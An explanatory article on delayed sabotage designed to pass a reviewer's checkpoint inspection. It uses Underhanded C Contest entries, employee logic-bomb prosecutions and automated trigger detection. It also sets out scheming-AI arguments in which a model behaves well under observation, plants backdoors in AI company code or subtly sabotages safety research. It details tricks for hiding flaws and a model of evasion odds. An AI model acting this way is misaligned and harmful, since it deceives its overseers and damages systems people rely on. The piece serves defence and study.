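# Time-delayed sabotage designed to pass a reviewer's inspection

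## What delayed sabotage is and why a single review can miss it

Delayed sabotage is harm that a worker deliberately builds into a piece of work to take effect only after others have reviewed and accepted it. The worker may be a programmer, a contractor, a researcher or an AI system that writes code. The subject comes from computer security, where employees have sabotaged their employers' systems this way for decades. More recently it has become a concern of AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it.

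Suppose a water company pays a contractor to write its billing program. On 3 October the company's engineers finish checking the program, find every test bill correct and put it into service. The bills stay correct until 1 January, when the program starts adding two euros to each one, as the contractor intended all along. The arrival of 1 January is the trigger, the condition (a date, an event or an input) that sets off the harmful behaviour. The surcharge is the payload, the harmful behaviour itself. The 90 days in between are the dormancy, the time from acceptance of the work to the trigger.

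The engineers' check was a checkpoint review, an inspection of finished work at a fixed point before anyone accepts it or passes it on. Most organisations that check work do it this way. The contractor's plan relied on this practice, since the program did nothing wrong on any day when someone was looking at it.

### What a reviewer can see at the checkpoint

A reviewer can both read the work and run it. Reading covers more, because the text of a program determines what it will do on every date, including future ones. An engineer who reads the billing program line by line will see the instruction that compares today's date with 1 January, but she may not question it. Billing programs contain many legitimate date rules, since tariffs change at the new year and discounts expire, and she has to notice that one of these rules does something nobody asked for.

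A reviewer who reads source code also assumes that the computer will run what is written there. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that this assumption can be wrong. He altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, so that it added a backdoor, a hidden way in, whenever it compiled the Unix login command. The compiler also passed on the alteration whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete the alteration from the compiler's source code, and the login command stayed compromised "with no trace in source anywhere".

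Running the work shows only how it behaves under the conditions of the test. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* qualifies this slightly, because tests do rule out bugs for the inputs someone has tried, so a tester could in principle vouch for every date within 10,000 years of today. The water company's engineers could have exposed the surcharge by setting the test computer's clock forward to January. This is easy if the trigger is a date alone, but if it also requires one particular account number, ten years of dates and 100,000 accounts make some 365 million combinations. Reviewers can't test other conditions at all because they don't know of them, such as a message that the contractor will send next spring or a change to a system that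 the company has not bought yet.

### Three kinds of delay

The surcharge is an example of a hidden trigger, which in software is usually called a logic bomb. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a logic bomb as code that someone intentionally inserts to set off a malicious function "when specified conditions are met". A time bomb is a logic bomb triggered by a date. *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detector for Android Apps* (2021) describes a phone app that looks legitimate and turns malicious two weeks after installation. Conditions can also be narrower than a date. *TriggerZoo* (2022), which presents a collection of Android apps with logic bombs added for research, describes an app that secretly takes and sends off a photograph, but only on a phone that has two cameras and is connected to a Russian network, so a tester in any other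 country sees an ordinary app. Still, the condition and the payload are both somewhere in the program, and a reviewer who finds and understands that code has found the sabotage.

Delay can also come from a flaw that does harm only as use grows, with no trigger in the text. For example, the contractor could give the billing program room for 99,999 invoice numbers and let it start again from 1 when they run out, overwriting old invoices. At 400 bills a day, the company reaches that point after 250 days, but a test with a few hundred bills shows no problem. The reviewer can find only a limit that is too low, which is a common mistake among honest programmers. Even an engineer who spots it will probably report it as a mistake and not suspect the contractor. A test at full scale would expose the flaw but not whether it was deliberate.

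Delayed sabotage can also be a wrong result that later decisions rely on, with no software involved. Suppose the water company also asks the contractor how long its pipes will last. He reports forty years, although his measurements support twenty-five, and the company cancels its replacement programme. The harm then accumulates through decisions that other people make in good faith, and by the time the pipes burst, few people will remember where the estimate came from. To catch the wrong figure, a reviewer has to check the original measurements or take new ones, which can be as much work as the original study.

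### Why a scheming AI would wait

A human saboteur may wait because they would have a grudge only if they were dismissed, or because they want to be far away when things break. The argument for why an AI system might wait is more general. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) used "scheming" to mean that an AI system performs well in training in order to gain power later. The word is now also used somewhat more broadly, to mean behaving well under observation in order to pursue other goals later.

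Carlsmith considers an AI system that understands its situation, including the fact that people are training and testing it, and that has goals beyond the task at hand. If it acts on those goals straight away, its developers will notice and retrain or restrict it. If it behaves well instead, it may keep its goals intact until it has more freedom to act on them. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously because the same reasoning applies to nearly any long-range goal, so training would not have to produce one particular bad goal for scheming to result. His gut estimate was a probability of about 25% that baseline training methods, applied to a goal-directed and situationally aware system somewhat more capable than humans, would produce one that performs well in substantial part to preserve its goals until it can act on them. The idea predates his report, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing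 Technical Priorities* (2026) restates it as an incentive to hide one's true objective until human interference is no longer a threat.

*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, a game-theoretic paper from the Global Priorities Institute, considers someone who must decide from test results whether to deploy an AI agent that may not share her aims. The paper argues that if the agent can tell a test from real use, it will do whatever gets it deployed, whether or not it shares her aims, so the test is "worthless" for telling the two types of agent apart. An agent that cannot tell which situation it is in has to allow for the possibility that it is being watched at any time.

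Keeping quiet is not yet sabotage, but what Carlsmith called "early undermining" links the two. In early undermining, an AI system that is still too weak to escape human control does damage meant to be useful later. His examples include inserting backdoors into an AI company's code for use in a future escape, and producing safety research that will fail in ways that help a takeover. The backdoors are hidden triggers in the sense above, and the research gives wrong results that later decisions rely on.

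### Why waiting is also risky

Carlsmith himself set out many of the weaknesses in the case for patience. Training may keep changing the system's goals however well it behaves, so that its original goals don't survive. The escape may fail, and the less likely it is to succeed, the weaker the motive to prepare for it. A system whose goals extend only six months ahead gains nothing from an opportunity a year away. Some goals are also modest enough to satisfy now at little risk, and a system with such a goal has little to gain by waiting for power.

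The hardest of these problems for a would-be schemer is that it may be replaced before it can act. AI companies replace their models quickly, so the model that gets an opportunity may be two generations newer than the one that was waiting for it. Unless the newer model has similar goals, the older one has no reason to leave backdoors for it. In *Making deals with early schemers*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that an early schemer should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete, and that it keeps any influence only if a successor wins power and is willing to further its goals. Redwood therefore thinks that such a model might accept a deal with its developers and reveal itself.

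Redwood's scenario suggests that the objection applies more to open revolt than to sabotage. The fictional model never attempts a takeover, because no opportunity is worth the risk of getting caught. It does commit small acts of sabotage in safety research, where humans have trouble judging the quality of the work. These acts carry little risk, and the model has an immediate motive for them, which is to keep people from developing tools that could expose it.

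In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models the risk that a general AI system takes by cooperating with humans instead of seizing control at once. He assumes that humans shut down a cooperating system with a fixed probability p at each time step, so its chance of still running after t steps is (1 − p)^t. If p is 1% and the system values a reward one step away at 99% of a reward now, cooperating forever is worth about 50 steps of reward, while seizing control at once is worth 99 minus any loss from the attempt. The system therefore gains by seizing control if that loss is below about 49. Saklakov argues informally that in such a setting the best policy is to act immediately or never, since each step of waiting adds risk and brings no benefit.

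That conclusion depends on his assumption that an attempt to seize power succeeds whenever the system makes it. A schemer in Carlsmith's sense waits because an attempt would fail today but might succeed next year. Whether waiting helps the schemer therefore depends on whether its chance of success grows faster than its accumulated risk of discovery. Both authors reason from assumptions, and neither measured how any actual system behaves.

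### A simple model of the odds

The same form of calculation works for a single piece of sabotaged work, whoever produced it. Let r be the probability that the checkpoint review catches the sabotage. Let h be the probability that someone discovers it on any given day of dormancy, perhaps a maintainer who rereads the code or a colleague who stumbles on an odd result. The sabotage fires after T days only if the reviewer misses it, with probability 1 − r, and everyone else then misses it on each of the T days, with probability 1 − h each time:

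P(fires) = (1 − r)(1 − h)^T

Take r = 0.46, h = 0.005 and T = 90, the dormancy of the billing program. The reviewer misses the sabotage with probability 0.54. It survives 90 days at half a per cent a day with probability 0.995^90, or about 0.64. The product is about 0.34. Out of a hundred such sabotaged programs, the reviewers would stop 46, other people would find about 20 during the dormancy, and about 34 would fire. These values are illustrative and do not describe any real organisation. Other values of T and r, with h still at 0.005, give the following probabilities of firing:

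| Days of dormancy (T) | r = 0.20 | r = 0.46 | r = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 90 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 180 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 365 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

A stricter review lowers the chance that the sabotage fires at every length of dormancy. Longer dormancy also lowers it, provided that somebody keeps looking after acceptance. At h = 0.005, each further 138 days halves the chance. To get the same halving from the review alone, the company would have to raise r from 0.46 to 0.73. If nobody looks after acceptance, h is zero and the chance stays at 0.54 however long the sabotage lies dormant.

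The same numbers apply to the saboteur. A payload that ran during the tests would give itself away, so some delay helps him. After that, each extra day takes away half a per cent of his remaining chance of success, so he gains by waiting only if the damage he can do grows faster than that, doubling at least every 138 days or so. If he also fears punishment, the damage has to grow faster still.

The formula makes two assumptions that both tend to overstate the chance of catching sabotage. First, it treats each day's chance of discovery as independent of the other days and of the review, but a disguise that fooled the reviewer in October may well fool the maintainer in November for the same reason. Second, it holds h constant, although people reread some parts of a system every week and others never. Suppose half of all sabotaged items sit where discovery has a 1% chance each day, and half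 sit where nobody ever looks. The average h is still 0.005 initially, but with r at 0.46, the probability of surviving a full year and firing is about 0.28, compared with 0.09 under the constant-h formula. Nearly all the survivors are in the neglected half. The formula can also understate the chance of discovery, because a flaw that grows with use may produce small symptoms first, which raises h as the harm approaches. Finally, the formula assumes sabotage is present and leaves out how rare it is among honest work, which matters a good deal to a reviewer deciding how hard to look.

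## Contests in writing malicious code that looks innocent

Since 2004, programmers have competed to write underhanded code, which is readable source code that looks innocent to a reviewer but is malicious. Many entries are public, with explanations of how they work, so anyone can see what a careful reader might have missed.

Daniel Horn started the first contest in October 2004, a few weeks before the US presidential election. In *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest*, Horn (2004) cited the scandals over electronic voting as his inspiration and asked for C programs that seem to count votes correctly but don't. Each program had to read a string of letters, one per ballot, and print totals for Kerry, Bush, Nader and everyone else. It could always favour one candidate, or do so only on election day, 2 November.

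Under Horn's rules for the election-day programs in *The Obfuscated V contest*, the organisers would run each program on 1 November and expect a correct count. On 2 November, judges would read the code, pick the program that looked most correct and run it. That program would win if its count was now wrong.

### Programs that miscount only on election day

David Wheeler, a software security specialist who had entered the contest himself, later analysed the entries for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research organisation that works for the US government. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) covers 40 programs, nine of which gave wrong answers only on specific dates. Wheeler points out that good tests could have exposed the other 31, because they give wrong answers in some cases on any day. The nine would have passed every test before the election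 unless the tester had changed the computer's clock.

The best of the nine, by Paul Parkanzky, used the length of a word as its trigger. "Second" has one more letter than "first", so on 2 November a piece of text no longer fitted into the memory set aside for it, and the overflow gave votes to Bush. A reviewer searching for an instruction that changes the count on election day would not have found one. Wheeler's own date-specific entry was much cruder and ran different code on election day. The judges gave it 3.3 points out of 10 and Parkanzky's 7.0.

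Most entrants found it hard to hide a date trigger well. Wheeler marked each program that he thought would look suspicious to an experienced developer, even one who could not find the flaw. He marked six of the nine date-specific programs and only nine of the other 31. The numbers are small, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A program that behaves differently on one day needs code to make it do so, and a vote counter has little legitimate use for the date.

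### Flaws that pass for a beginner's mistake

Scott Craver, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, also entered Horn's contest and started the Underhanded C Contest the following year. He ran it from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. According to *International contest asks hackers to write 'evil' code* (2015), a press release from his university, he wanted to raise awareness of security problems and encourage research. The contest's site gives the main goal as writing source code that "easily passes visual inspection by other programmers".

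Entrants to the 2009 Underhanded C Contest had to write an airline luggage-routing program that misrouted a bag whenever a check-in clerk typed the right remark into the comment field. According to *The 2009 challenge* (Underhanded C Contest, 2009), short, readable code scored higher, as did code that stayed inconspicuous under syntax colouring, where an editor shows the elements of a program in different colours. A flaw was worth more if its author could pass it off, once discovered, as a "newbie coding mistake". Entries also earned a bonus if the trigger looked innocent in retrospect, since the airline might later audit its luggage records.

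Sam Blackburn won with a program that censored swear words in clerks' comments about bags. A missing comma in its word list made one replacement too long, so typing "damn" in a comment deleted that bag's record. The programmer could call the missing comma a mistake, and the clerk could say he was only swearing. Mason Malone's entry also gave the programmer an excuse, but the clerk had none because the comment that triggered it looked like a hacking attempt.

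Deniability matters even when reviewers catch the flaw, because a programmer whom nobody suspects can try again. Suppose reviewers catch each attempt independently with probability 0.46, the illustrative value used for the billing program, and treat every flaw they catch as an honest mistake. A programmer who tries five times then gets at least one flaw past them with probability 1 − 0.46^5, or about 98%. If he were fired the first time he was caught, his chance would be 54%.

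### The 2015 winner

For the 2015 contest, Craver worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that tries to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction. It paid the $1,000 prize. In the contest's scenario, two countries have agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads, and inspectors want to confirm that each warhead contains real fissile material, such as plutonium. A radiation scan would show this, but it would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design, so the countries agree on a program that compares the scan with a reference pattern and outputs only "yes" or "no". Entrants had to write the comparison so that the host country could get a "yes" for a fake warhead.

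Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, reports more than 40 submissions. About a third used the same trick, a calculation with an undefined result that makes a later comparison come out wrong. Most of these missed the shortlist, some because the trigger was too contrived and others because they left out a check that C programmers expect to see. Some entrants put the trigger outside the scan. Stephen Oman's program accepted fakes if someone tampered with the computer's clock during a scan. Gregory Stewart's worked properly until it had compared enough scans to use up a reserve of memory, after which the result depended only on the first value in each scan. His flaw, like the invoice limit in the billing program, does harm only as use grows.

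The winner, Linus Åkesson, wrote only 66 lines of code, published in Åkesson (2016), *Faking Fissile Material*. His program relies on confusing two of C's number types, which fix how many bytes of memory a number takes up. Two of its files use the same type name, but it means an eight-byte number in the first and a four-byte number in the second. The second file has the wrong meaning because it doesn't include a header, a file of shared definitions. When code in the first file passes a scan to code in the second, the second reads each eight-byte number as two four-byte numbers.

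Åkesson explains in *2015 spoilers* that this makes the program use only the left half of the scan, where it registers the positions of the peaks but hardly their heights. A country could take out most of the fissile material and add another radioactive substance whose peaks fall in the ignored half. Åkesson tried this on 1,000 artificial materials, pairing each with a forgery that contained 10% of the real material. A large proportion of the forgeries failed, but he noted that a cheating country could choose the one that worked best.

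Craver liked the entry because the host country would not have to tamper with the computer, and because nothing else in the code looks unusual to a reader who misses the type confusion. The error is also hard for a compiler to detect, since C compilers normally process one file at a time and each file is correct on its own. In *Winner of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest Announced*, an online discussion in which he appears to have answered readers' questions, Craver said that only a tool that examines both files together would catch the mismatch.

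One such tool is link-time optimisation, a setting in the widely used C compiler GCC that processes all the files of a program together. MCU on Eclipse's *GNU Link Time Optimization finds non-matching Declarations* shows it reporting a mismatch between files that the compiler alone could not detect. A simpler approach is to check for the missing header instead of the mismatch. Microchip's *-Wmissing-prototypes* describes a compiler warning about functions that a file defines without an earlier declaration, and Åkesson's second file contains such a function. A programmer who responded by including the header would bring the two conflicting definitions into the same file, where the compiler can compare them. However, neither of GCC's standard bundles of warnings includes this one, so someone has to switch it on.

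The missing header also would not prove bad intent. When a contributor to GCC (2014) checked the compiler's own source code with a closely related warning, some of the functions it flagged were in files that had left out a header they should have included. Honest and experienced programmers make this mistake, and the contest rules reward malicious code that can pass for an honest mistake.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative said in *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that there were no standards for writing or reviewing code for arms control verification. Inspectors had methods for gaining confidence in hardware, such as random selection and reverse engineering, but no agreed way to develop software that both sides could trust.

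### Why contest results give no catch rate

The contests don't measure a catch rate, which is the share of sabotaged items that a reviewer identifies. The judges know that every entry is malicious, whereas a reviewer at work reads mostly benign code and has little reason to suspect any particular file. The judges also see no benign programs, so their false alarm rate can't be measured. The published winners were chosen from several dozen attempts because they are hard to spot.

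A contest program is short enough for a reader to examine every line closely, while an employee sabotaging real software can bury a flaw in thousands of lines. But contestants write the whole program and can shape all of it around the flaw. An employee usually has to fit the change into code that other people wrote and will keep changing.

The contests do show that an expert who knows a program is malicious can still fail to find out why. In *2014 Winners*, Craver (2015) describes this happening to him. The 2014 task was to write surveillance software for a social network, and the software had to give away to users that someone was watching them. Domenico Andriole's entry was very short and readable, but Craver stared at it for some time without finding the bug. It was in another part of the program, mentioned in passing in a comment, that downloads the user's profile picture. A user who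 controls the picture's address can see the download happen.

Wheeler examined the entries in Horn's contest using the organisers' one-line explanation of each flaw. In four cases he found that the explanation was wrong or misleading, or that the attack it described was missing from the published code. The organisers blamed the miscount in Ryan Cumings's program on a zero in place of a letter O. The program did contain that zero, but an arithmetic operation elsewhere caused the miscount. Wheeler concluded that such a flaw can be hard to find even for someone who knows the code is malicious and has a hint about why.

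### Wheeler's test of countermeasures

Wheeler wanted to know how much of this code simple precautions would expose, and had found no evidence that anyone had measured it. He first gathered public samples, starting with the contests by Horn and Craver. He also found contests for cryptography (2014 to 2018), JavaScript (2015) and Solidity (2017), a language for contracts that run automatically on a blockchain. A contest for the Rust language seems to have attracted no entries. His list also includes some informal challenges from a website for programmers, one of which asked for a program that seems to print a sequence of numbers but prints an April Fools' message on 1 April.

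The JavaScript contest had 34 valid entries, and its organiser noticed how well comments disguised malicious code. Several entrants put a link to a popular programming help site next to the malicious code, where a reviewer would assume it explained something unusual. The organiser admitted that he found it easier to skip code with a good comment above it.

Wheeler drew up 15 countermeasures from these samples and the literature. Some make code easier to read correctly: colours and fonts that set similar characters apart, comments on lines of their own, and automatic reformatting to a layout that the author doesn't control. Others use software to check the code's text (compiler warnings, security analysers) or the program as it runs (checks for memory errors, tests with random inputs, tests that reach every part of the code). He also proposed banning dangerous constructs, confusable characters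 and stray symbols. Three more concern the language itself: making undefined operations behave safely, changing the language, or switching to a safer one. The last is to keep studying new tricks. The Solidity developers had already done some of this shortly before their contest began, when they added warnings about code that gives a new meaning to one of the language's built-in names. Many entries used that trick anyway, and the developers said afterwards that their solution was not yet complete.

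Wheeler then assessed five countermeasures on the 40 programs from Horn's contest. The first was a large set of GCC warnings. The second was a strict limit on macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler replaces with other code and which can make a familiar word mean something else. He also considered a ban on names that look like digits, a tool that checks for memory errors while the program runs, and a combination of syntax colouring and reformatting to reveal code hidden among comments. His appendix gives these results:

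| Countermeasure | Programs exposed (of 40) | Exposed by no other countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| GCC warnings | 15 | 7 |
| Limits on macros | 9 | 5 |
| Ban on look-alike names | 8 | 6 |
| Memory checks at run time | 5 | 2 |
| Colouring and reformatting of comments | 2 | 1 |

The five countermeasures together exposed 30 of the 40 programs, or 75%. Nine of those 30 were exposed by two countermeasures each. The countermeasures did about as well against delayed sabotage, exposing seven of the nine date-specific programs, though compiler warnings exposed only two of those seven.

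Of the ten programs that escaped, Wheeler thought six would look suspicious to a human reviewer anyway. Another used misleading indentation, which GCC should have caught, but its warning had a bug that Wheeler reported. The remaining three contained small errors. One prepared only part of a table, one converted a number to the wrong type, and one checked for a lower-case "n" twice when it should have checked for a capital as well. Wheeler believed additional warnings could catch all three.

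Programs that the judges scored highly were no harder for the tools to detect. The countermeasures exposed seven of the eight programs that scored 6.0 or more, compared with 23 of the 32 that scored lower. The judges also gave points for creativity, so their scores only roughly measure how well a program would fool a reader. Still, the result fits Wheeler's observation that much underhanded code relies on mistakes that programmers often make by accident. For example, a compiler can easily report confusion between = and == that a tired reader would miss, a trick that an attacker also tried in the Linux kernel in 2003.

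The 75% figure probably overstates how well the countermeasures work. Wheeler acknowledges that he chose them after reading the programs, and said he aimed only to show that a few simple measures can often detect such code. He ran the compiler on every program but relied on his own judgement for much of the rest. The entrants also did not need to get past these particular checks, whereas an employee who knows which warnings his company uses can test his code against them before handing it in. For example, Wheeler's set did not include the warning designed to flag Åkesson's missing header.

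Wheeler also did not measure how many alarms the same rules would raise on honest code. He counted a compiler warning as a detection only if it pointed directly at the sabotage. Many of the programs set off other warnings, and a developer could have fixed all of them without removing the sabotage. But in ordinary work nobody knows which warnings matter. Wheeler cites a study by Les Hatton, who applied a well-known set of C rules to real programs and found far too few real problems among the false alarms. Reviewers who get many false alarms may stop reading them closely.

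Wheeler noticed that the flaws became easier to find as he read more of the programs. He had read them roughly from hardest to easiest, which could explain it. He also suspected, but did not test, that practice helped, and he suggested training reviewers on samples of underhanded code.

### Why cryptographic code needs specialists

Wheeler's countermeasures target code that does something other than what it appears to do. Many winners of the cryptography contest instead exploited technical weaknesses in the cryptography itself, so a reviewer could understand every line and still approve the program. For example, a program might pick its secret keys at random from a range that is too small. The code does what it appears to do, and a compiler wouldn't warn about it. To catch the flaw, the reviewer needs to know how large the range must be to prevent an attacker from trying every key, which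 most programmers have never had to learn.

Wheeler did not study these entries in detail, but he concluded that specialists must review such code in depth. He thought the simpler countermeasures would still help them indirectly. If tools catch misleading comments and look-alike letters, specialists can spend their time checking whether the method is sound.

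## Logic bombs planted by employees

Employees who plant logic bombs have often disguised their code less carefully than contest entrants, who know that judges will read it. The employees had little reason to expect anyone to read theirs. Davis Lu, a software developer at the power management company Eaton, named one piece of his code "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the Microsoft system in which many companies keep their list of user accounts. The code locked out everyone else if Lu's account was not enabled.

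US prosecutors charged Lu, as they had Tim Lloyd, Roger Duronio and David Tinley before him. The four cases span more than twenty years and show who could notice the sabotage and what finally exposed it.

### Lloyd, Duronio and Tinley

Omega Engineering dismissed Tim Lloyd, a network administrator, on 10 July 1996. Three weeks later, the central file server at the company's manufacturing plant in Bridgeport, New Jersey, failed because a time bomb set for 30 July had destroyed the programs that ran the machines. Computerworld's *Court reinstates guilty verdict on computer saboteur* puts Omega's losses at more than $10 million, plus $2 million for reprogramming, and reports that the company eventually laid off 80 people. A jury convicted Lloyd in May 2000. The trial judge threw out the verdict, but an appeals court reinstated it, and Lloyd received 41 months in prison.

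Roger Duronio, a systems administrator at the brokerage firm UBS PaineWebber, quit on 22 February 2002, unhappy about his bonus. On 4 March, his logic bomb began deleting files on more than 1,000 of the firm's computers. Duronio had also bet against shares in the parent company, UBS, because he expected the damage to lower their price. The plan failed, and prosecutors added securities fraud to the charges. He received 97 months in prison, and the court ordered him to pay UBS $3.1 million.

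David Tinley, a contract programmer for Siemens, built spreadsheets that would malfunction after a certain time so that the company would pay him to fix them. This went on for about two years, until he had to hand over his administrative password while he was out of town and Siemens discovered the logic bombs. He pleaded guilty in July 2019 and received six months in prison.

By then, Tinley's payload had gone off repeatedly without anyone recognising it as sabotage. The failures looked like the ordinary faults of old spreadsheets, and because Tinley had written the spreadsheets he repaired, he could explain each failure however he liked. The 2009 Underhanded C Contest similarly rewarded flaws that could pass for a beginner's mistake.

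### Davis Lu at Eaton

Lu joined Eaton in 2007. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, he began sabotaging the company's systems after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access. One of his programs made the server crash or hang by repeatedly starting new threads (parallel tasks within a running program) and never ending them. He also deleted colleagues' profile files. His IsDLEnabledinAD code, which prosecutors called a kill switch, activated on 9 September 2019 when Eaton placed him on leave and asked for his laptop, and it affected thousands of users around the world.

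By then Eaton had been looking into server trouble for some time. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment announcement, *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*, describes a crash on about 4 August 2019 that locked employees out of production servers. The company found unauthorised code on one server, along with code that deleted user profiles. PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'*, drawing on a court filing, adds that the engineers traced the code to a computer using Lu's user ID and to a server that only he could access. The kill switch was on the same server. ITPro, however, indicates that other developers could also access the server. If so, a colleague could have opened the file with Lu's initials in its name at any time.

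The public accounts do not establish whether the engineers had found the kill switch before Eaton disabled Lu's account. If they had not, the company's response to the first sabotage set off the second. The accounts also differ on whether Eaton placed Lu on leave that day or dismissed him, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* reports. The difference did not affect the trigger, because the code checked only his account.

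The department does not say when Lu wrote the kill switch. Its account implies that the malicious code was in place by 4 August, so it would have been dormant for at least 36 days. It could have been dormant for up to about 20 months, if Lu wrote it at the start of 2018.

A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release. Security Boulevard's *Developer Sentenced to Four Years for Sabotaging Employer’s Systems* (2025) cites a report in which Eaton's investigators put the losses at more than $360,000 and said removing his code had taken more than a year. His lawyer said Lu still maintained his innocence and was considering an appeal.

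In the table, dormancy for Lloyd and Duronio runs from the day they left, so the true figures are longer.

| Author and company | Access | Trigger | Dormancy | Damage | What exposed it | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd, Omega | Network administrator | A date, 30 July 1996 | At least 3 weeks | Over $10 million in losses, $2 million in reprogramming, 80 layoffs | The payload | 41 months |
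| Duronio, UBS PaineWebber | Systems administrator | A date, 4 March 2002 | At least 10 days | Files deleted on over 1,000 computers; $3.1 million in restitution | The payload | 97 months |
| Tinley, Siemens | Contract programmer | A set period of time | Not public; the scheme ran for about 2 years | Repeated malfunctions and repair fees | Handing over his password | 6 months |
| Lu, Eaton | Software developer | His own account being disabled | Probably 36 days to 20 months | Thousands of users affected; over $360,000 in losses | Crashes caused by his other code | 48 months |

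### No second reader

None of the published accounts mentions a colleague who reviewed the malicious code before it went live. Lloyd and Duronio administered the machines they sabotaged, and Tinley's password kept Siemens staff out of his work. These cases therefore don't show how well a checkpoint review catches a logic bomb, because there seems to have been no checkpoint. In the formula for the odds of sabotage firing, r was zero, so the code could be caught only if someone stumbled on it, which had a daily chance of h.

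All four men had a motive connected with their job or their pay, but only Lu wrote his employment status into the trigger. Lloyd and Duronio set their bombs to go off on dates after they had left. A reviewer who searched Omega's server for Lloyd's name would probably have missed the bomb, since the code only needed to check the date. Searching for employees' names or account checks would have been a good way to find Lu's.

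In every case the payload, or other sabotage by the same person, did damage before anyone identified the author. But employees at other companies have found logic bombs in time:

- At the investment bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, other programmers discovered a bomb that prosecutors accused Tony Xiaotong Yu of planting in 1996. Its trigger date was 20 July 2000, and cleaning up reportedly took several months.
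- At Medco Health Solutions, the administrator Yung-Hsun Lin planted a bomb in October 2003 to go off on his birthday the following year. A programming error stopped it from working. He corrected the error and reset the bomb for his next birthday, and another administrator found it a few months before that date. Lin received 30 months in prison.
- At the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the contractor Rajendrasinh Makwana planted a bomb on the day of his dismissal, 24 October 2008. It could have wiped all 4,000 of the company's servers on 31 January. Fannie Mae discovered it after five days, with 94 days to go, and Makwana received 41 months.

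A longer dormancy gives others more time to find a bomb. Lin's error gave his colleagues an extra year, and one of them found the bomb. With the illustrative h of 0.005 used earlier, a bomb has a 16% chance of surviving an extra year. The Fannie Mae bomb was meant to lie dormant for just over three months but was found in less than a week.

Fannie Mae dismissed Makwana in the early afternoon, and he planted the bomb before the company revoked his network access. Revoking his access before dismissing him would have prevented this. The same precaution would not have helped Eaton, because disabling Lu's account set off his code. An employer who suspects sabotage therefore has reason to search the systems a person controls before disabling that person's account, or at least to prepare for something to break when it disables the account. However, searching first lets the suspect keep his access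 for longer.

### The cases that never reach court

A logic bomb appears in court records only if someone finds it, recognises it as deliberate, identifies the author and tells the authorities. The records therefore omit bombs that nobody has found and those whose damage was mistaken for an ordinary failure. Tinley's bombs passed for ordinary failures for two years, and might have done so for longer if he had not gone out of town. Employers can also settle quietly, particularly when they find the bomb before it does harm and do not want customers to hear about it.

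This can distort even simple comparisons. Suppose employees plant 100 bombs and colleagues find 50 before they fire. If employers report 10% of the bombs found early and 60% of those that fire, prosecutors will hear of 5 early discoveries and 30 late ones. In their records, 86% of bombs will have fired before anyone found them, when the true share is 50%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but because such a distortion is possible, the four cases above can't be read as evidence that colleagues usually notice too late.

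The court record may also overstate the share of bombs discovered early, if many others go off and look like accidents. Prosecuted saboteurs may also be less careful than others. Lu put his initials in the name of his kill switch and ran malicious code under his own user ID. His internet searches on how to hide processes and quickly delete files became evidence against him.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

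When a judge sentenced Lu, a Justice Department official said he had used "his access and technical knowledge" to sabotage the company. An AI agent that writes or maintains software would have both, because it needs permission to change the code and has to learn how the system works to do the job well. Like Lloyd or Duronio, it would not have to break in. If nobody else reads the agent's code, the company has the same weakness that these employers had.

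Duronio was angry about a bonus, Lu had lost responsibilities, and Tinley wanted fees. A manager who knows about a dismissal or pay dispute can watch that person's systems more closely for a while. Carlsmith's argument for AI scheming, however, requires only long-range goals that differ from the developers', not a grievance, so there may be no comparable event to alert anyone.

Prosecution also deters people, and it has no direct equivalent for AI models. Developers can retrain or replace a model, but the human cases provide no evidence on whether that threat would restrain it. Those cases do suggest that punishment is an imperfect deterrent for people, since Lu's sabotage came more than a decade after Duronio was sentenced to over eight years in prison.

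### Searching for triggers automatically

Software might be able to check code that colleagues don't read. Much of the research on this concerns Android phones, because app stores receive too many apps for people to read each one. TriggerScope, a tool that searches for logic bombs in Android apps, looked especially promising because its developers reported a false alarm rate close to 0.3%. The tool was not public, but Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, rebuilt it from its published description and publicly released their version, TSOpen.

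TSOpen uses static analysis, meaning that it examines a program without running it. The analysis has five steps:

1. The tool maps which instructions can follow which. An Android app has no single starting point, so this includes working out how the phone can start each part of the app.
2. It tracks values that come from the clock, the phone's location or incoming text messages, through whatever calculations the app performs on them.
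3. For each instruction, it works out which conditions must hold for the instruction to run.
4. It marks a condition as suspicious if it compares one of the tracked values with a fixed value in the code, such as a particular date.
5. It checks whether the instructions behind a suspicious condition include a sensitive operation, one that could harm the user or expose private data. If they do, it flags the pair.

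The third step simplifies the conditions for reaching an instruction, because a program can reach the same instruction by several routes. Suppose an app sends a message if (p and q) or (not p and q) is true. This condition simplifies to q. If p is a date check, the tool might report it without this simplification, even though it has no effect on the message. In the last step, the tool also follows variables that the guarded code changes, because a date check may only set a marker that another part of the app reads later.

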